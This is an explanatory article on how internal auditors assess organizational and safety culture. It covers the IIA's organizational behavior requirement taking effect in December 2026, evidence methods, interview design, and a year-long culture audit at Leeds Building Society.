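# Internal Audits of Organizational and Safety Culture

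## What a culture audit is and what it has to prove

A culture audit examines how people in an organization decide, behave and treat one another, and why. The organization's own auditors or outsiders may carry it out. Its usual purpose is to tell a board of directors whether people at work act as the leaders say they should, which directors cannot see from the boardroom. The method grew out of ordinary internal auditing and keeps its form, in which an auditor compares a state of affairs with a standard and reports the difference. Both parts of the comparison are harder with culture, because the standard is often vague and part of the state of affairs is in people's heads.

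### Internal audit and its engagements

An organization's internal audit function reviews its governance, risk management and controls, and is independent of the managers it reviews. External auditors come from an outside firm and give an opinion on the financial statements. The head of internal audit, the chief audit executive, normally has two reporting lines. The functional line runs to the board or its audit committee, which approves the audit plan and decides the audit head's evaluation and pay. The administrative line covers expenses and day-to-day matters, and at listed companies it usually runs to the chief financial officer. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 audit heads, mostly in the United States and Canada, and found that 85% had a functional line to a board, audit committee or equivalent.

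This arrangement gives auditors some protection from an annoyed manager but much less from the culture, since, as employees, they are part of it. Many audit heads also run programs that a culture audit would need to examine. In the same survey, a little over a third were responsible for the ethics or whistleblower program. *Auditing Culture*, a practice guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, advises against assigning auditors who helped build such a program to the audit. Small teams may have no one else, and must then disclose the conflict.

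Auditors call a single audit assignment an engagement. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) list its steps in order. Auditors notify the managers concerned and assess the risks in the area, meaning what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much it would matter. Based on that assessment, they set the objectives and scope, choose the criteria (the standard they will compare the area against) and write a work program of tests. They gather and analyze evidence, evaluate any gaps between what they found and the criteria, decide on recommendations or action plans, and report a conclusion. Later they check whether managers did what they promised.

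The practice guide uses an invented recruitment audit to show where culture enters. The risk is that the company hires too late. The auditors sample 20 of the year's 100 hiring requests and find that managers submitted all of them on time, but that job postings appeared an average of 90 days later. Human resources directors were taking 60 days to review each request, and by the time the jobs were posted, the business had lost a quarter of its budgeted staffing. An ordinary audit could stop there and recommend a review of the department's workload. To find out what people did when the official process failed them, the guide adds tests of whether business units filled the gap with unapproved contractors or pushed junior staff into jobs for which they had no training.

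In what the IIA calls the integrated approach, auditors add questions about culture to an audit of something else. In a targeted engagement, they pick processes that relate to culture, such as complaint handling or discipline, and test them across the organization. A top-down audit starts with senior leaders and works through every layer to individual employees. It is the most ambitious of the three and, according to the IIA's guide, difficult for most organizations.

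### The four parts of a finding

A finding is a gap between what should be and what is. Auditors commonly set it out in four parts: criterion, condition, cause and consequence.

Suppose an audit's criterion is a chemical company's policy that tells operators to stop a process whenever they doubt an instrument, and promises that nobody will suffer for stopping. The condition is what the auditors find in a year of shift logs, which record 40 cases of an operator doubting an instrument but only two stops. The cause, according to the auditors, is that supervisors lose part of their bonus for every hour of lost production and, by several operators' accounts, talk operators out of stopping. The consequence is that the plant often runs on readings its operators distrust, so a real fault could continue until something leaks.

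Each part needs its own proof, and some parts are harder to prove than others. Anyone can check the count against the log. The cause is an inference and could be wrong. Operators may have rechecked the instrument in the other 38 cases and found no fault, in which case the bonus explains nothing. To test the cause, the auditors would have to trace what happened in those cases or make a comparison with shifts whose supervisors have no such bonus. The recommendation depends on the cause, so if the bonus was the problem and the company retrains its operators instead, auditors will find the same problem next year.

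Auditors may also lack a criterion to judge culture against. When leaders have never defined the culture they want, auditors feel pressed to recommend the standard themselves, according to Bryant Richards, an accounting professor and former internal auditor quoted in the IIA's 2024 briefing *Social/Human Capital/Culture*. They would then be auditing against a standard they had proposed. The practice guide suggests using the code of conduct, ethics policies, or the risk appetite statement, in which an organization sets out how much risk of each type it will accept. These are easier to test, but they cover less than culture does. For example, all of a company's employees may comply with its code and still be afraid to bring the chief executive bad news.

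### What the word "culture" covers

Culture here means the shared assumptions, values and habits that shape how people in an organization decide and act. Organizational behavior is the observable part of culture and consists of the choices people make at work and how they deal with one another. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior* (2025), a requirement for internal auditors from December 15, 2026, covers this behavior. Climate is what staff perceive to be expected and rewarded at a given time. Most "culture surveys" measure climate, which can change within weeks of a new boss or a round of layoffs.

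Two narrower terms come from particular industries. In finance, risk culture means the norms that govern how people notice, discuss and take risks. Safety culture is the part of an organization's culture that governs how it treats hazards that could cause serious harm. The term came into use after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986.

At the chemical plant, the two stops in 40 cases are behavior. An operator's answer to "do you feel free to stop the process?" is evidence of climate. If operators take for granted that lost production damages a career more than a small leak does, that belief is part of the culture, specifically the safety culture. The belief may also be limited to one site. Departments and locations often have their own subcultures, so a company-wide average can fail to describe any of them accurately.

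The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein divided culture into three levels, which *Under the Surface* (Richards and Richards, 2024) applies to auditing. Artifacts are what a visitor sees and hears, such as dress, office layout, jargon and the stories people tell. They are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Stated values ("espoused values" in Schein's terms) appear in mission statements, codes and charters. They are convenient audit evidence because they are written down, but a department can update a procedure and then ignore it. Underlying assumptions have the most influence on behavior. They are the shared beliefs about what leads to success or failure, what keeps a person safe and who has power.

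Shared assumptions are also the level of culture that no one can observe directly. People rarely state the assumptions they share, because they take them for granted, and they may be unable to report them even to an interviewer they trust. An auditor has to infer them from artifacts, stated values and behavior, and the same facts usually fit several assumptions. Richards and Richards give the example of a company that is slow to fix the problems its auditors report. The same delays would result if its managers regarded the auditors as adversaries, felt safer where nobody could hold them responsible, or thought that internal audit had no real authority.

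Checking how the same managers handle a regulator's findings can narrow the choice. They would probably fix those findings on time if the delays come from internal audit's lack of authority, but late if they are avoiding responsibility. Neither pattern would prove what the managers believe, but either could be strong evidence against one of the explanations.

### Kinds of evidence and how they go wrong

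| Evidence | What the auditor observes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What many staff report about their workplace, in a form that allows comparison between units | Staff who fear exposure give safe answers; averages hide one bad unit |
| Interviews | How individuals explain decisions and events | People justify themselves; interviewers hear what they expect |
| Observation | How people handle disagreement and bad news in meetings | People behave better in front of an auditor; a few meetings may not be typical |
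| Documents | Policies, minutes, and reasons put on record | Authors write down intentions and leave out arguments |
| Incentive analysis | What pay, promotion, targets and status reward in practice | The auditor finds a pressure but not how people responded to it |
| Behavioral indicators | Recorded facts such as overdue fixes, hotline reports and management overrides of controls | One number has opposite readings: few reports may mean few problems or much fear |

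Surveys are the most familiar tool. The Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the United Kingdom and Ireland, warns audit committees that staff surveys are at best an indirect observation of behavior, and that the results may be skewed where people cannot speak openly. The results are therefore likely to look too good in the organizations whose boards most need a warning. Even honest answers describe only what staff perceive, and they don't show whether good scores go with fewer accidents.

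The usual remedy is triangulation, which means checking a conclusion against several kinds of evidence whose errors differ. Its value depends mostly on that difference in errors. Suppose a survey misses a serious fear of speaking up in 30% of the organizations where it exists, and interviews miss it equally often. If the failures are independent, both methods miss it in only 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If both fail for the same reason, because frightened staff keep quiet to everyone, both miss it in close to 30% of cases and the interviews add almost nothing. Shift logs or bonus rules would be a better second source, since their accuracy depends much less on what employees are willing to tell an auditor.

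A global bank described in the practice guide shows how difficult this is to do well. The bank sent staff at all levels questionnaires on cooperation, openness and ethical standards, and summarized the answers each quarter. Its auditors used the answers to plan other engagements, each of which then included a statement on the same three subjects. A senior committee separately reviewed fraud, harassment claims, pay and sales practices, using monthly metrics. The chief audit executive combined everything in one report, which the guide presents as a comprehensive view of the bank's cultural risks. The report was broad, but the questionnaire answers influenced it both directly and through the other audits, so some of the agreement among its sources was probably not independent. The guide does not compare the report with later events at the bank to show whether it was right.

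### Why auditors took up culture, and how many do it

The 2008 financial crisis led bank supervisors to pay attention to culture. Banks that failed or needed rescue had risk limits, risk committees and internal auditors, so supervisors began to look at how people had used these controls, whether anyone had challenged a profitable trading desk, and what behavior bonuses had encouraged. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published guidance for supervisors on assessing risk culture. According to the Chartered IIA, scandals in media, food, retail and health care widened the demand for scrutiny of culture. Its code for financial services recommends that internal audit cover an organization's risk and control culture.

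Culture auditing has grown slowly. Audit heads in the Internal Audit Foundation's late 2025 survey expected to give governance and culture together 4% of their audit plans, compared with 9% for cybersecurity. At listed companies outside finance, the share for governance and culture was 2%. Richards and Richards report that the overall share had been 3% to 4% every year since 2016. These figures understate the work somewhat, because nearly two-thirds of audit leaders say they consider governance and culture throughout their plans. In Europe, the Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27* surveyed 797 audit heads and senior auditors in spring 2026. They ranked culture 11th of 16 risks in both importance and audit effort, so they give it about the priority they think it deserves. They ranked it 13th for how well their organizations manage it. Worldwide, 23% of respondents to the survey for the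 IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026* put culture among the five areas that take the most audit time.

Full audits of culture are rarer than these figures might suggest. The IIA briefing cites a 2023 survey by AuditBoard, a seller of audit software, in which 41% of audit teams looked for root causes within individual audits, 40% observed behavior, and 10% carried out standalone culture audits. The briefing reports that 20% of organizations did not assess culture at all, while AuditBoard's *Executive Behavior Is Top Indicator of Culture Risk* (2023) reports that 37% did not formally assess it. The word "formally" may account for the difference. *From burning platform to strategic priority* (Chambers, 2025) summarizes a follow-up survey of more than 400 risk, audit and compliance professionals as showing that most internal auditors still treat culture as an occasional topic. The software company behind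 that survey has an interest in finding a shortfall, but the professional bodies' surveys give little reason to doubt the result.

Auditors have also acknowledged that their evidence on culture is softer than usual. In a report based on a survey in late 2015, the Chartered IIA asked audit committees to accept less hard evidence than in traditional audits, and some differences of opinion. Under the IIA guide, auditors can report on culture without a rating, or even in an informal talk with the board. That is reasonable for a warning, since a board can respond to a hunch by ordering a closer look. Assurance goes further, giving the board a conclusion it can rely on, backed by evidence, about whether something meets stated criteria. Directors may then decide not to look any closer. The cases that follow, from banks, a building society and two industrial sites, bear on when evidence about culture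 is good enough to justify assurance.

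## The internal audit profession's requirement on organizational behavior

The IIA has drawn up a common minimum for auditors who have no criterion to judge culture against. Its *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement*, issued on December 15, 2025, becomes mandatory for internal auditors on December 15, 2026, so nobody yet knows how they will apply it then. A topical requirement supplements the IIA's general standards for one area of risk. This is the third, after ones on cybersecurity and third-party relationships, according to Accounting Today's *IIA issues requirements for organizational behavior*.

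The document lists 15 points that auditors must assess: four on governance, four on risk management and seven on controls. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement User Guide* (2025) suggests evidence for each point, but auditors do not have to follow the suggestions.

### When auditors have to use it

The requirement does not oblige anyone to audit culture. Audit heads still choose engagements based on their own assessment of the organization's risks, and one who never ranks behavior high enough may never plan an audit of it. The 15 points apply in three situations: when behavior is the subject of a planned audit, when it comes up during an audit of something else, and when someone requests an audit of it outside the plan.

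The second situation applies most widely, because behavior can come up in almost any audit. *Auditing Culture and Culture in Audit*, an article by the training firm ACI Learning, advises auditors who notice something seriously wrong, such as mistreatment of employees, to raise it with their own leaders, who can decide how much it matters. Under the new rule, auditors must also consider whether the 15 points apply and record their conclusion.

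Auditors may exclude any of the points, but they must document why. They can document their reasons once for the whole audit plan, and can spread the points over several engagements. Reviewers check for conformance when they assess the quality of the audit function. If the auditors lack the necessary knowledge, the audit head can hire outsiders. If the function lacks resources, the audit head must tell the board how that affects the work.

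These rules leave the audit head considerable discretion. The IIA requires them for assurance but only recommends them for advisory work, in which auditors give advice without a formal conclusion. An audit head who expects an awkward result could therefore offer the board an advisory review instead. A written reason for leaving something out at least gives a later reviewer something to challenge.

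### From culture to behavior

In the user guide, the IIA concedes that auditing culture has not become widespread, despite wide agreement that cultural problems often contribute to serious control failures. To address this, it changes the object of the audit from "culture" to "organizational behavior misaligned with organizational objectives." It defines culture as the choices employees make, how they work together, and what drives that behavior, whether formal, such as targets and bonuses, or informal, such as shared beliefs.

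Evidence of behavior is easier to find than evidence of shared beliefs. An auditor has to interpret what people feel to judge whether a department has a "blame culture", but can find out what happened to the last ten employees who reported their own mistakes by looking at their appraisals, pay and assignments.

The change also lets auditors judge behavior against the organization's own objectives, so they no longer need to propose an ideal culture themselves. In a 2015 article in the Journal of Accountancy, a practitioner named Pett asked who gets to define good culture: "Is that just what the CEO says it is?" The board and the auditors might each answer differently.

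The guide also recommends that organizations measure behavior separately from its drivers and results. Reports through a speak-up channel are data on behavior, role clarity is a driver, and customer complaints are a result. If complaints rise, managers who track the three separately, rather than combining them in a single "culture score," can check whether behavior also changed and what might have changed it.

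The weakness of this criterion is that auditors take the objectives as given. The IIA's *Organizational Behavior's Impact on Success* (2025), a briefing for boards, cites Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft as a case in which leaders' focus on short-term profit and speed to market reportedly discouraged engineers from voicing safety concerns. Engineers who kept quiet were, in a sense, doing what their leaders wanted. Auditors would have seen a misalignment only if they had compared the engineers' behavior with the company's safety objectives rather than its delivery targets. The same problem arises wherever an organization has promised both speed and safety, as AI labs have. The term "organizational objectives" in the final text is broad enough to include safety, but the text does not tell auditors what to do when objectives conflict.

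### Governance

The four governance points concern the board and senior management. Auditors assess whether leaders have arranged roles "to avoid unintended consequences as a result of misaligned organizational behavior," such as conflicts of interest or unclear decision-making. They would ask for organization charts, committee terms of reference and lists of who may approve what, then trace a few real decisions to see who made them. One of the guide's two case studies covers a government housing department, where the auditors check whether the people responsible for policy compliance are separate from those who oversee contractors.

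Auditors also look for "individual and group accountability for behavioral expectations." They could test this by checking whether several known breaches changed any manager's rating or bonus. This would be a better test than job descriptions and signed statements, which are easy to collect.

The other two points cover monitoring and policy. The organization must regularly monitor, evaluate and challenge "the alignment between behavioral insights and organizational objectives," and act when they diverge. Auditors would ask for the board's dashboard and the minutes of meetings where it was discussed. The guide recommends that each measure have a threshold at which someone looks into it, so auditors can find the months when a measure crossed its threshold and see what the directors did. Policies on behavior must be up to date, and staff must know and use them in decisions. Auditors can check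 whether managers revised a policy after an incident exposed a gap in it.

### Risk management

The organization must treat bad behavior as a risk like any other. It must have "appropriately defined an approach to managing behavioral risks," including which kinds of behavior matter most to its objectives. At the housing department, these risks include employees' reluctance to challenge public officials and favoritism in allocating homes. The auditors check that the risks are in the department's risk register and that managers have considered them and acted where necessary.

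Monitoring must be "adequate and timely," and its results must reach stakeholders. The IIA lists warning signs that organizations could track, including unchallenged decisions, punishment for honest mistakes, conflicting targets, high staff turnover and many near misses. The housing department tracks grievances, informal complaints from tenants and how quickly it replies to public records requests. Auditors would need to check that such figures are reliable and that people discuss them, because a dashboard that nobody has ever questioned is weak evidence of monitoring.

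The last two points deal most directly with behavior. Stakeholders must learn of any gaps "between behavioral expectations and actual behaviors," together with their root causes. The organization must then close the gaps with input from those stakeholders, track the work to completion and measure whether it was enough. Auditors would ask for the register of actions, with an owner, a deadline and a definition of success for each. They could then pick some actions that managers have marked as complete and measure the behavior again. The guide suggests observation, surveys or other audit techniques for this. An action has failed if managers closed it because everyone had attended a workshop, but meetings still run as they did before.

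### Controls

The seven points on controls cover the ordinary ways managers influence how people behave. The evidence in this table follows the IIA's suggestions, and the tests illustrate how auditors could check both that a control exists and that it works.

| What auditors must assess | Evidence to ask for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the organization has "designed an approach to identify and mitigate patterns of behavior" that threaten its objectives | Reviews of completed projects; root cause analyses | Pick a failed project and see whether the review looked for causes in behavior |
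| Whether it sets "a clear and consistent tone" and collects feedback on it | Leaders' messages; staff surveys and focus groups | Ask staff at several levels what they think leaders want, and compare the answers |
| Whether it encourages people to report harmful behavior, protects them and resolves the reports | Hotline records; rules against retaliation | Follow the later pay and ratings of people who reported openly |
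| Whether incentives are "aligned with organizational objectives and regulatory requirements," with penalties for improper behavior | Bonus rules; promotion criteria; disciplinary records | Compare the people who won promotion with those who broke the rules |
| Whether "a process is in place to manage issues," including repeated bad behavior | Issue logs; action plans | Trace one recurring problem from the first report to the fix, and see if it came back |
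| Whether training on behavior is periodic and effective | Course content; completion records | Compare behavior before and after the course |
| Whether hiring and onboarding "incorporate behavioral competencies" | Interview guides; scoring records | Look for people whom managers hired despite poor scores on behavior |

Incentives probably deserve the most work, because a bonus can undo much of what the other six controls achieve, as Wells Fargo's sales targets did. The guide recommends checking that goals are achievable, that short-term goals do not undermine long-term results, and that the consequences of cheating far outweigh the gains. It also warns against penalties so harsh that they discourage reporting. An auditor who looked only at a strict disciplinary policy might count it as a strength, even though it could be why few employees use the hotline.

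The IIA presents the guide's two case studies as applying all 15 points on the final list, but neither covers hiring. Auditors who used them as a template would also omit hiring, and would then have to justify the omission.

### What the consultation changed

According to the IIA's *Report on the Development and Public Consultation Processes* (2025), the public could comment on a draft of the requirement from July 8 to August 22, 2025, through a survey in eight languages. The IIA received 405 completed surveys with 665 specific comments, and seven letters. It also met with other interested groups. Staff used an AI tool to initially sort the comments into themes, then checked the result. The response was modest for an association with more than 265,000 members, although some respondents answered for a whole organization or audit function.

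In many of the comments, respondents asked when the requirement would apply, who was responsible for what, and how it fitted with frameworks their organizations already used. The IIA separated the board's role, which is to oversee, from senior management's, which is to act. It also mapped the 15 points to COSO's two widely used frameworks for internal control and risk management, and clarified that organizations could handle behavior within their existing risk or ethics programs.

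Another theme was adaptability. Auditors in government, in small teams and in some countries doubted that they could assess everything in the draft. The IIA added the housing department case and one about a fictional construction company with 50 employees, which uses a locked suggestion box instead of a hotline and spreadsheets instead of dashboards. The third theme was education, which covered training, documentation and the definition of terms. The IIA replied that auditors need not be experts in organizational behavior.

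Some wording changes between the IIA's *Public Consultation Draft Organizational Behavior Topical Requirement* (2025) and the final version affect its meaning. The draft's first point on controls began "Behavioral risk reviews are used." In the final version, the organization has "designed an approach," so it could meet the requirement with a well-designed approach that it rarely uses. The draft also had organizations compare "behavioral patterns," or what people do, with their objectives. The final text replaces this phrase with "behavioral insights," or information about what people do, which the IIA illustrates with personnel data, compliance reports and audit findings.

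The IIA made these edits because it wanted principles that a small company could meet in its own way, and a formal "behavioral risk review" may be too much for a company of 50 people. Other edits made the text slightly stricter. For example, the organization must now communicate gaps in behavior "consistently" as well as effectively. Overall, though, the edits gave organizations more freedom in how they comply and auditors more responsibility for deciding whether an approach is substantive.

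### Good controls and bad behavior

A company could have every committee, dashboard and hotline that the IIA describes and still behave badly. Most of the 15 points concern an organization's arrangements for managing behavior, and none calls for an overall conclusion on how its people behave. The IIA itself presents the requirement as a way to judge whether "control processes related to behavior" are well designed and work.

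In the guide's example of a construction company, the auditors never visit a building site to see whether crews follow safety procedures, even though one of the company's risks is that crews will rush or skip them to meet deadlines. The auditors instead verify that this risk is in the register, that managers discuss safety reports each month, and that the senior manager holds a "lessons learned" session after a project fails. They also interview some workers about training and check whether anyone uses the suggestion box.

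Suppose the box received five notes last year, and the senior manager answered all five promptly. The reporting channel would look sound. The auditors then take the year's ten safety incidents and ask the crews what they knew beforehand. Someone had seen the hazard in eight cases but had told a manager in only one. The channel works for the few who use it, but seven of the eight hazards that workers had seen went unreported. The true number might be higher, because some workers would not admit to having known. Auditors can run this test with a few days of interviews and no theory of culture, but they need a list of problems that did not come from the reporting channel.

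In the user guide, the IIA replies that boards should require evidence of what employees do and should concentrate on what is "known to be happening" instead of on what leaders intend. Audits and other assurance reviews should test how stated expectations influence behavior in practice. When managers claim to have fixed a problem, auditors may look for a change in behavior as well as a completed action plan. An auditor who followed this advice would very likely have visited the building site.

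This is a good response to the criticism that the IIA has overlooked behavior, but a weaker one to the criticism that its rules do not require auditors to examine behavior, because the guide's suggestions are optional. After the consultation, the IIA deleted "at a minimum" from the guide so that nobody would mistake its suggestions for obligations. One auditor could therefore meet the requirement by reading policies and minutes and another by testing what people did, and their boards might not know which kind of audit they had received.

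The mandatory text gives an auditor who wants to examine actual behavior a strong argument for doing so. The organization must report gaps between expected and actual behavior, and it can't do that unless someone has found out how people actually behave. If managers have no such evidence, the auditor can report its absence as a finding. If they do, the auditor can check it against an independent source, as with the incidents and the suggestion box. Without that check, a clean report supports only the conclusion that the organization has reasonable arrangements for noticing and correcting bad behavior. A board couldn't rely on the report to conclude that people behave well, because the auditors wouldn't have tested that.

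Some Dutch practitioners have a deeper objection, to the philosophy of control that the requirement takes for granted. In slides on the website of IIA Netherlands, the Dutch institute, a presenter asks auditors whether this philosophy fits the way their own organization tries to influence people. The presenter proposes an additional or alternative method that focuses on what drives behavior, reasoning that every risk results from a choice, made by a person whose values and beliefs are shaped by context. The objection has some force, since a hotline and a training course will do little if everyone at a company believes that complaining ends careers. But the IIA's definition of culture includes such drivers, and auditors have to assess how the organization communicates the root causes of bad behavior, so the two approaches are closer than the slides suggest.

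### Whether to audit behavior on its own

The requirement leaves open whether behavior should have its own audit, but there are practical reasons to examine it within other audits instead. In the Journal of Accountancy article, a practitioner named Parillo argued that an audit devoted to culture can make staff nervous and their answers less accurate. An ordinary audit also starts from something specific that could go wrong, so the auditors know which behavior to look for. In the guide's example of a cybersecurity audit, they assess whether an attacker could get in partly by examining how often staff fail tests with fake phishing emails, whether incentives reward risky shortcuts, and whether employees feel able to report unsafe practices.

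The objection about controls applies more strongly to the guide's example of a standalone audit. In that example, the auditors review the board's terms of reference, the reports it receives, the risk framework, hiring, training and speak-up channels. They would learn a lot about the organization's arrangements, but could finish the audit without watching anyone make a decision.

Still, some patterns are hard to see in a single audit. A poor manager may explain why one team hides bad news, but ten teams that hide it probably share a cause. Bonus rules and reporting channels usually cover the whole organization, so it makes sense to examine them in one place. The guide's remaining example does this for incentives, in response to signs that pressure was affecting behavior in several business units.

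For most organizations, it seems better to start by spreading the 15 points across ordinary audits, and to add a separate audit where several of those suggest the same cause. A standalone audit is easier to justify when the board wants one conclusion about the whole organization and will pay for enough testing of behavior to support it.

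## A year-long culture audit at Leeds Building Society

Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender owned by its savers and borrowers, carried out a standalone audit of its whole culture about ten years before the IIA wrote its 15 points. It had 719,000 members, 67 branches, 1,300 staff and assets of £13.5 billion, according to its *Annual Report & Accounts 2015*. The fullest description of the audit is *Leeds Building Society*, a short case study by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which is responsible for Britain's corporate governance code.

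### Why the auditors began, and what they covered

The audit was prompted by a 2014 Chartered IIA report on culture and internal audit and that year's Risk Outlook from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how British financial firms treat customers. The chief internal auditor thought the team was well suited to the work because it was independent and good at getting people to talk. The Chartered IIA had listed conditions for success, including support from senior leaders, a clear mandate and a confidential way for staff to respond. Leeds appears to have met all three, since the board approved the scope and approach and the auditors promised confidentiality.

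The chief executive took full responsibility for the society's culture on the board's behalf, which helped the auditors but may also have put them in an awkward position. According to the society's annual report for 2018, the chief internal auditor reports to the chair of the audit committee, with a secondary reporting line to the chief executive. If this was also true in 2014, the auditors were assessing a culture for which one of their own bosses was responsible.

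The team found little guidance on method, so it designed its own. It chose to cover culture as a whole, reasoning that risk culture was only one part of it, and settled on six themes:

- tone at the top
- risk culture
- governance
- member value
- aspirational values
- colleague advocacy

The FRC does not define these terms. "Member value" presumably meant what the society's owners got from it, and "colleague advocacy" meant whether staff would speak well of it. The auditors treated each theme as a separate audit, reusing results from other audits where they could, and the work took a year.

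### Enablers, drivers and beliefs

For each theme, the auditors compared the controls they would expect with the controls that existed, as in any audit. They then sorted the controls into three categories by how they could test them. The tests in the last column are examples.

| Category | What it covered | How the auditors tested it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablers | Processes and frameworks that support the desired culture | Mostly ordinary audit methods | Check that new staff receive the speak-up policy and that the board reviews it |
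| Drivers | Incentives for the right behavior, through hiring, reward and performance management | Mostly ordinary audit methods | Compare bonus decisions with records of broken rules |
| Beliefs | What staff felt and believed, and how they behaved | Interviews and focus groups | Ask staff what happened after the last mistake in their team |

Executive pay illustrates what auditors can and cannot learn from documents. Most executive directors at Leeds could earn a bonus of up to 75% of salary, and those in control functions, such as the chief risk officer, up to 50%. Their objectives for 2015 covered growth, profit, business transformation and risk management. The remuneration committee awarded between 81% and 86% of the maximum, after a risk assessment gave it no reason to cut the awards. An auditor could check all of this against the scheme's rules and the committee's papers. Those documents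 would not show whether a branch manager had concluded that growth mattered more than careful lending, so the auditors also had to talk to people.

One weakness of the scheme is that it grouped actual behavior with belief and tested both through conversation. Staff can describe how they behave, but error logs, complaint files and overdue actions would have been a useful second source of evidence about behavior.

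### Interviews with 200 staff, and a scale from 1 to 16

The auditors spoke to about 200 people, or 15% of the workforce, in individual interviews and focus groups. The sample ranged from board members to branch staff and covered all grades, departments and locations. Experienced senior auditors led the sessions after training meant to keep them consistent. Each session lasted between an hour and an hour and a half, so interviewing all 200 people individually would have taken 200 to 300 hours, not including analysis.

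Participants scored their own responses from 1 to 6, and the auditors stored the scores in a database to look for patterns. This made the answers easy to compare. But as in a survey, participants could choose safe answers, and they had more reason to do so with an auditor in the room than on an anonymous form.

The team also drew up a "Culture Maturity Path" with 16 points, running from "exacting" to "exonerating," and asked staff to place the society on it. They then asked every board member where the culture was and where they would like it to be. Suppose staff put the society at 5 on average, while directors put it at 9 and wanted 10. The directors would think they had nearly reached their goal, until they saw that the staff's average was five points short of it.

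This scale seems to differ from most maturity scales, on which a higher score is better. The best position is probably somewhere in the middle, because a lender that excuses everything is in as much trouble as one that forgives nothing. The auditors therefore needed the directors to choose a target.

The comparison also depends on directors and cashiers reading the scale in the same way. *Auditing Risk Culture* (Arzadon, Du Preez and Sheedy, 2021), a guide from the Australian institute of internal auditors, recommends "behavioral anchors," descriptions of what people do at each level. In its example on reporting mistakes, staff conceal them at the lowest level, report them in adequate detail at the middle level, and report them thoroughly and on time at the highest. Without such anchors, a four-point gap could simply mean that the two groups understood "exonerating" differently. The FRC does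 not mention any anchors for the 16 points.

### How to write and run a structured interview

In a structured interview, the auditor asks everyone in a sample the same set of questions. To write one, the auditor can start from a criterion, such as "staff report their own mistakes promptly and do not suffer for it," and work out what people would describe if it were true and if it were false. The question should make either answer easy to give. "Do you feel comfortable reporting mistakes?" fails, because everyone knows the approved answer. It is better to ask for an event:

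- "Tell me about the last mistake you know of in your team. Who found out about it, and when?"
- "When did you last tell your manager something they did not want to hear? What did they do in the week after that?"
- "Think of a recent day when you could not both meet a target and follow the procedure. What did you do?"

People will still pick events that flatter them, but an event has a date and usually a record, so the auditor can check a reported mistake against the error log. Answers of "I can't think of one" are also worth counting. If 18 of 20 people in a department can't remember anyone giving the manager bad news, the department's records may show whether there was any to report.

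The interviewer asks the questions in the same words each time, then follows up neutrally ("What happened then?"). Arzadon and colleagues advise a non-judgmental manner and open, non-leading questions. They also warn against relying on interviewers' impressions of what came up most often. Auditors should instead mark each passage in the transcripts that touches on a theme and count the marked passages. A point that many people raise without prompting carries more weight than one they merely agree with.

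As another safeguard, ICAEW's *How to audit culture* (2018), a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, suggests that auditors ask themselves what they had concluded by the end of planning and how well the fieldwork supported those conclusions. If they write the conclusions down before fieldwork starts, a reviewer can see whether the interviews changed their minds.

A promise of confidentiality needs limits that everyone understands beforehand. According to the Australian guide, people typically worry about what auditors will do if someone discloses misconduct, whether managers will know who took part, and whether the auditors will use the answers in other audits. The last worry was reasonable at Leeds, where staff could expect the same audit team to return.

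Focus groups show how widely people share a view, and some participants open up once a colleague has done so. Others stay quiet because they disagree with the group, and no auditor can guarantee that everyone will keep the discussion confidential. It helps to group people of similar rank and to hold some individual interviews, as Leeds did. This kind of interviewing takes particular skill, and the Dutch central bank uses psychologists for it.

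### The team that nobody interviewed

A 15% sample is large enough for some purposes. For example, if 30% of all staff held a belief, a random sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of that figure, provided people answered honestly.

The sample is much less reliable for finding a problem in one team. If auditors draw 15% of staff at random, each person has an 85% chance of being left out. The chance that they leave out everyone in a team of ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so they would miss about one such team in five. If the society's 1,300 staff all worked in teams of ten, about 26 of the 130 teams would have no interviewee, and another 45 would have only one. For a branch with five staff, the chance of missing everyone is 44%.

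These figures hold only if everyone the auditors meet tells them about the problem. If only half do, the chance of hearing about it from any given team member falls from 15% to 7.5%, and the chance that nobody in the team mentions it rises to about 46% (0.925¹⁰).

This matters because a subculture can be as small as one manager's team, as Arzadon and colleagues point out. Leeds did better than a purely random draw by covering every department and location, but a large department can contain many teams. Auditors would have to interview about 26% of staff, or nearly 340 people, to cut the chance of missing a ten-person team to 5%.

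A cheaper option is to interview one person from each of the 130 teams and use the other 70 interviews to follow up on what they say. However, a manager can easily guess who spoke when only one team member was interviewed, and that person may not be typical of the team.

### Two cheaper designs

Few audit functions can spend a year on one engagement. James Roth, a consultant writing for the IIA in 2019, discusses a much lighter method, in which auditors add an employee questionnaire to an audit they are already doing. Everyone in the audited team can receive it, which largely removes the sampling problem. BAE Systems, a defense company, also examines culture during its ordinary audits. According to the Chartered IIA, its auditors use a checklist of cultural points in each audit and talk to a wider sample of people than before. They needed extra training in interviews and surveys.

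Arzadon and colleagues are wary of surveys with fewer than ten questions, because their model of risk culture has four dimensions and each typically needs three to six questions. They also advise against reporting results for groups with fewer than about ten responses, since staff may fear that managers will identify them. Auditors could then report on a ten-person team only if every member replied. At a response rate of 60%, a team would need at least 17 people. Many of the teams that interviews are likely to miss are therefore also too small for a survey.

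A questionnaire of five or six questions is probably best used to decide what to ask next. The results are also hard to combine into a picture of the whole organization, because auditors may visit one department a year or more after another, and the culture may have changed in between.

The Australian guide is a way of planning the work, and auditors can use it for small or large audits. It has ten steps:

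1. Review the current approach and internal audit's role.
2. Set ground rules and goals.
3. Discuss the approach with the board, managers and other teams that assess culture.
4. Agree how to judge culture, including the behavioral anchors.
5. Choose a method.
6. Draft a work program.
7. Choose and train the auditors.
8. Collect and analyze the data.
9. Communicate the results.
10. Monitor what managers do about them.

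A surface-level assessment uses surveys, existing data and observations from ordinary audits to find where problems may be developing, but it cannot establish whether a bad incident reflects a norm. A "deep dive" looks for causes by examining a few divisions or teams for up to several months, usually led by one or two specialists. A third method uses surface-level assessments to choose targets for deep dives, and normally takes two to three years to develop. ICAEW says most audit functions have also needed two to three years to establish an approach to culture.

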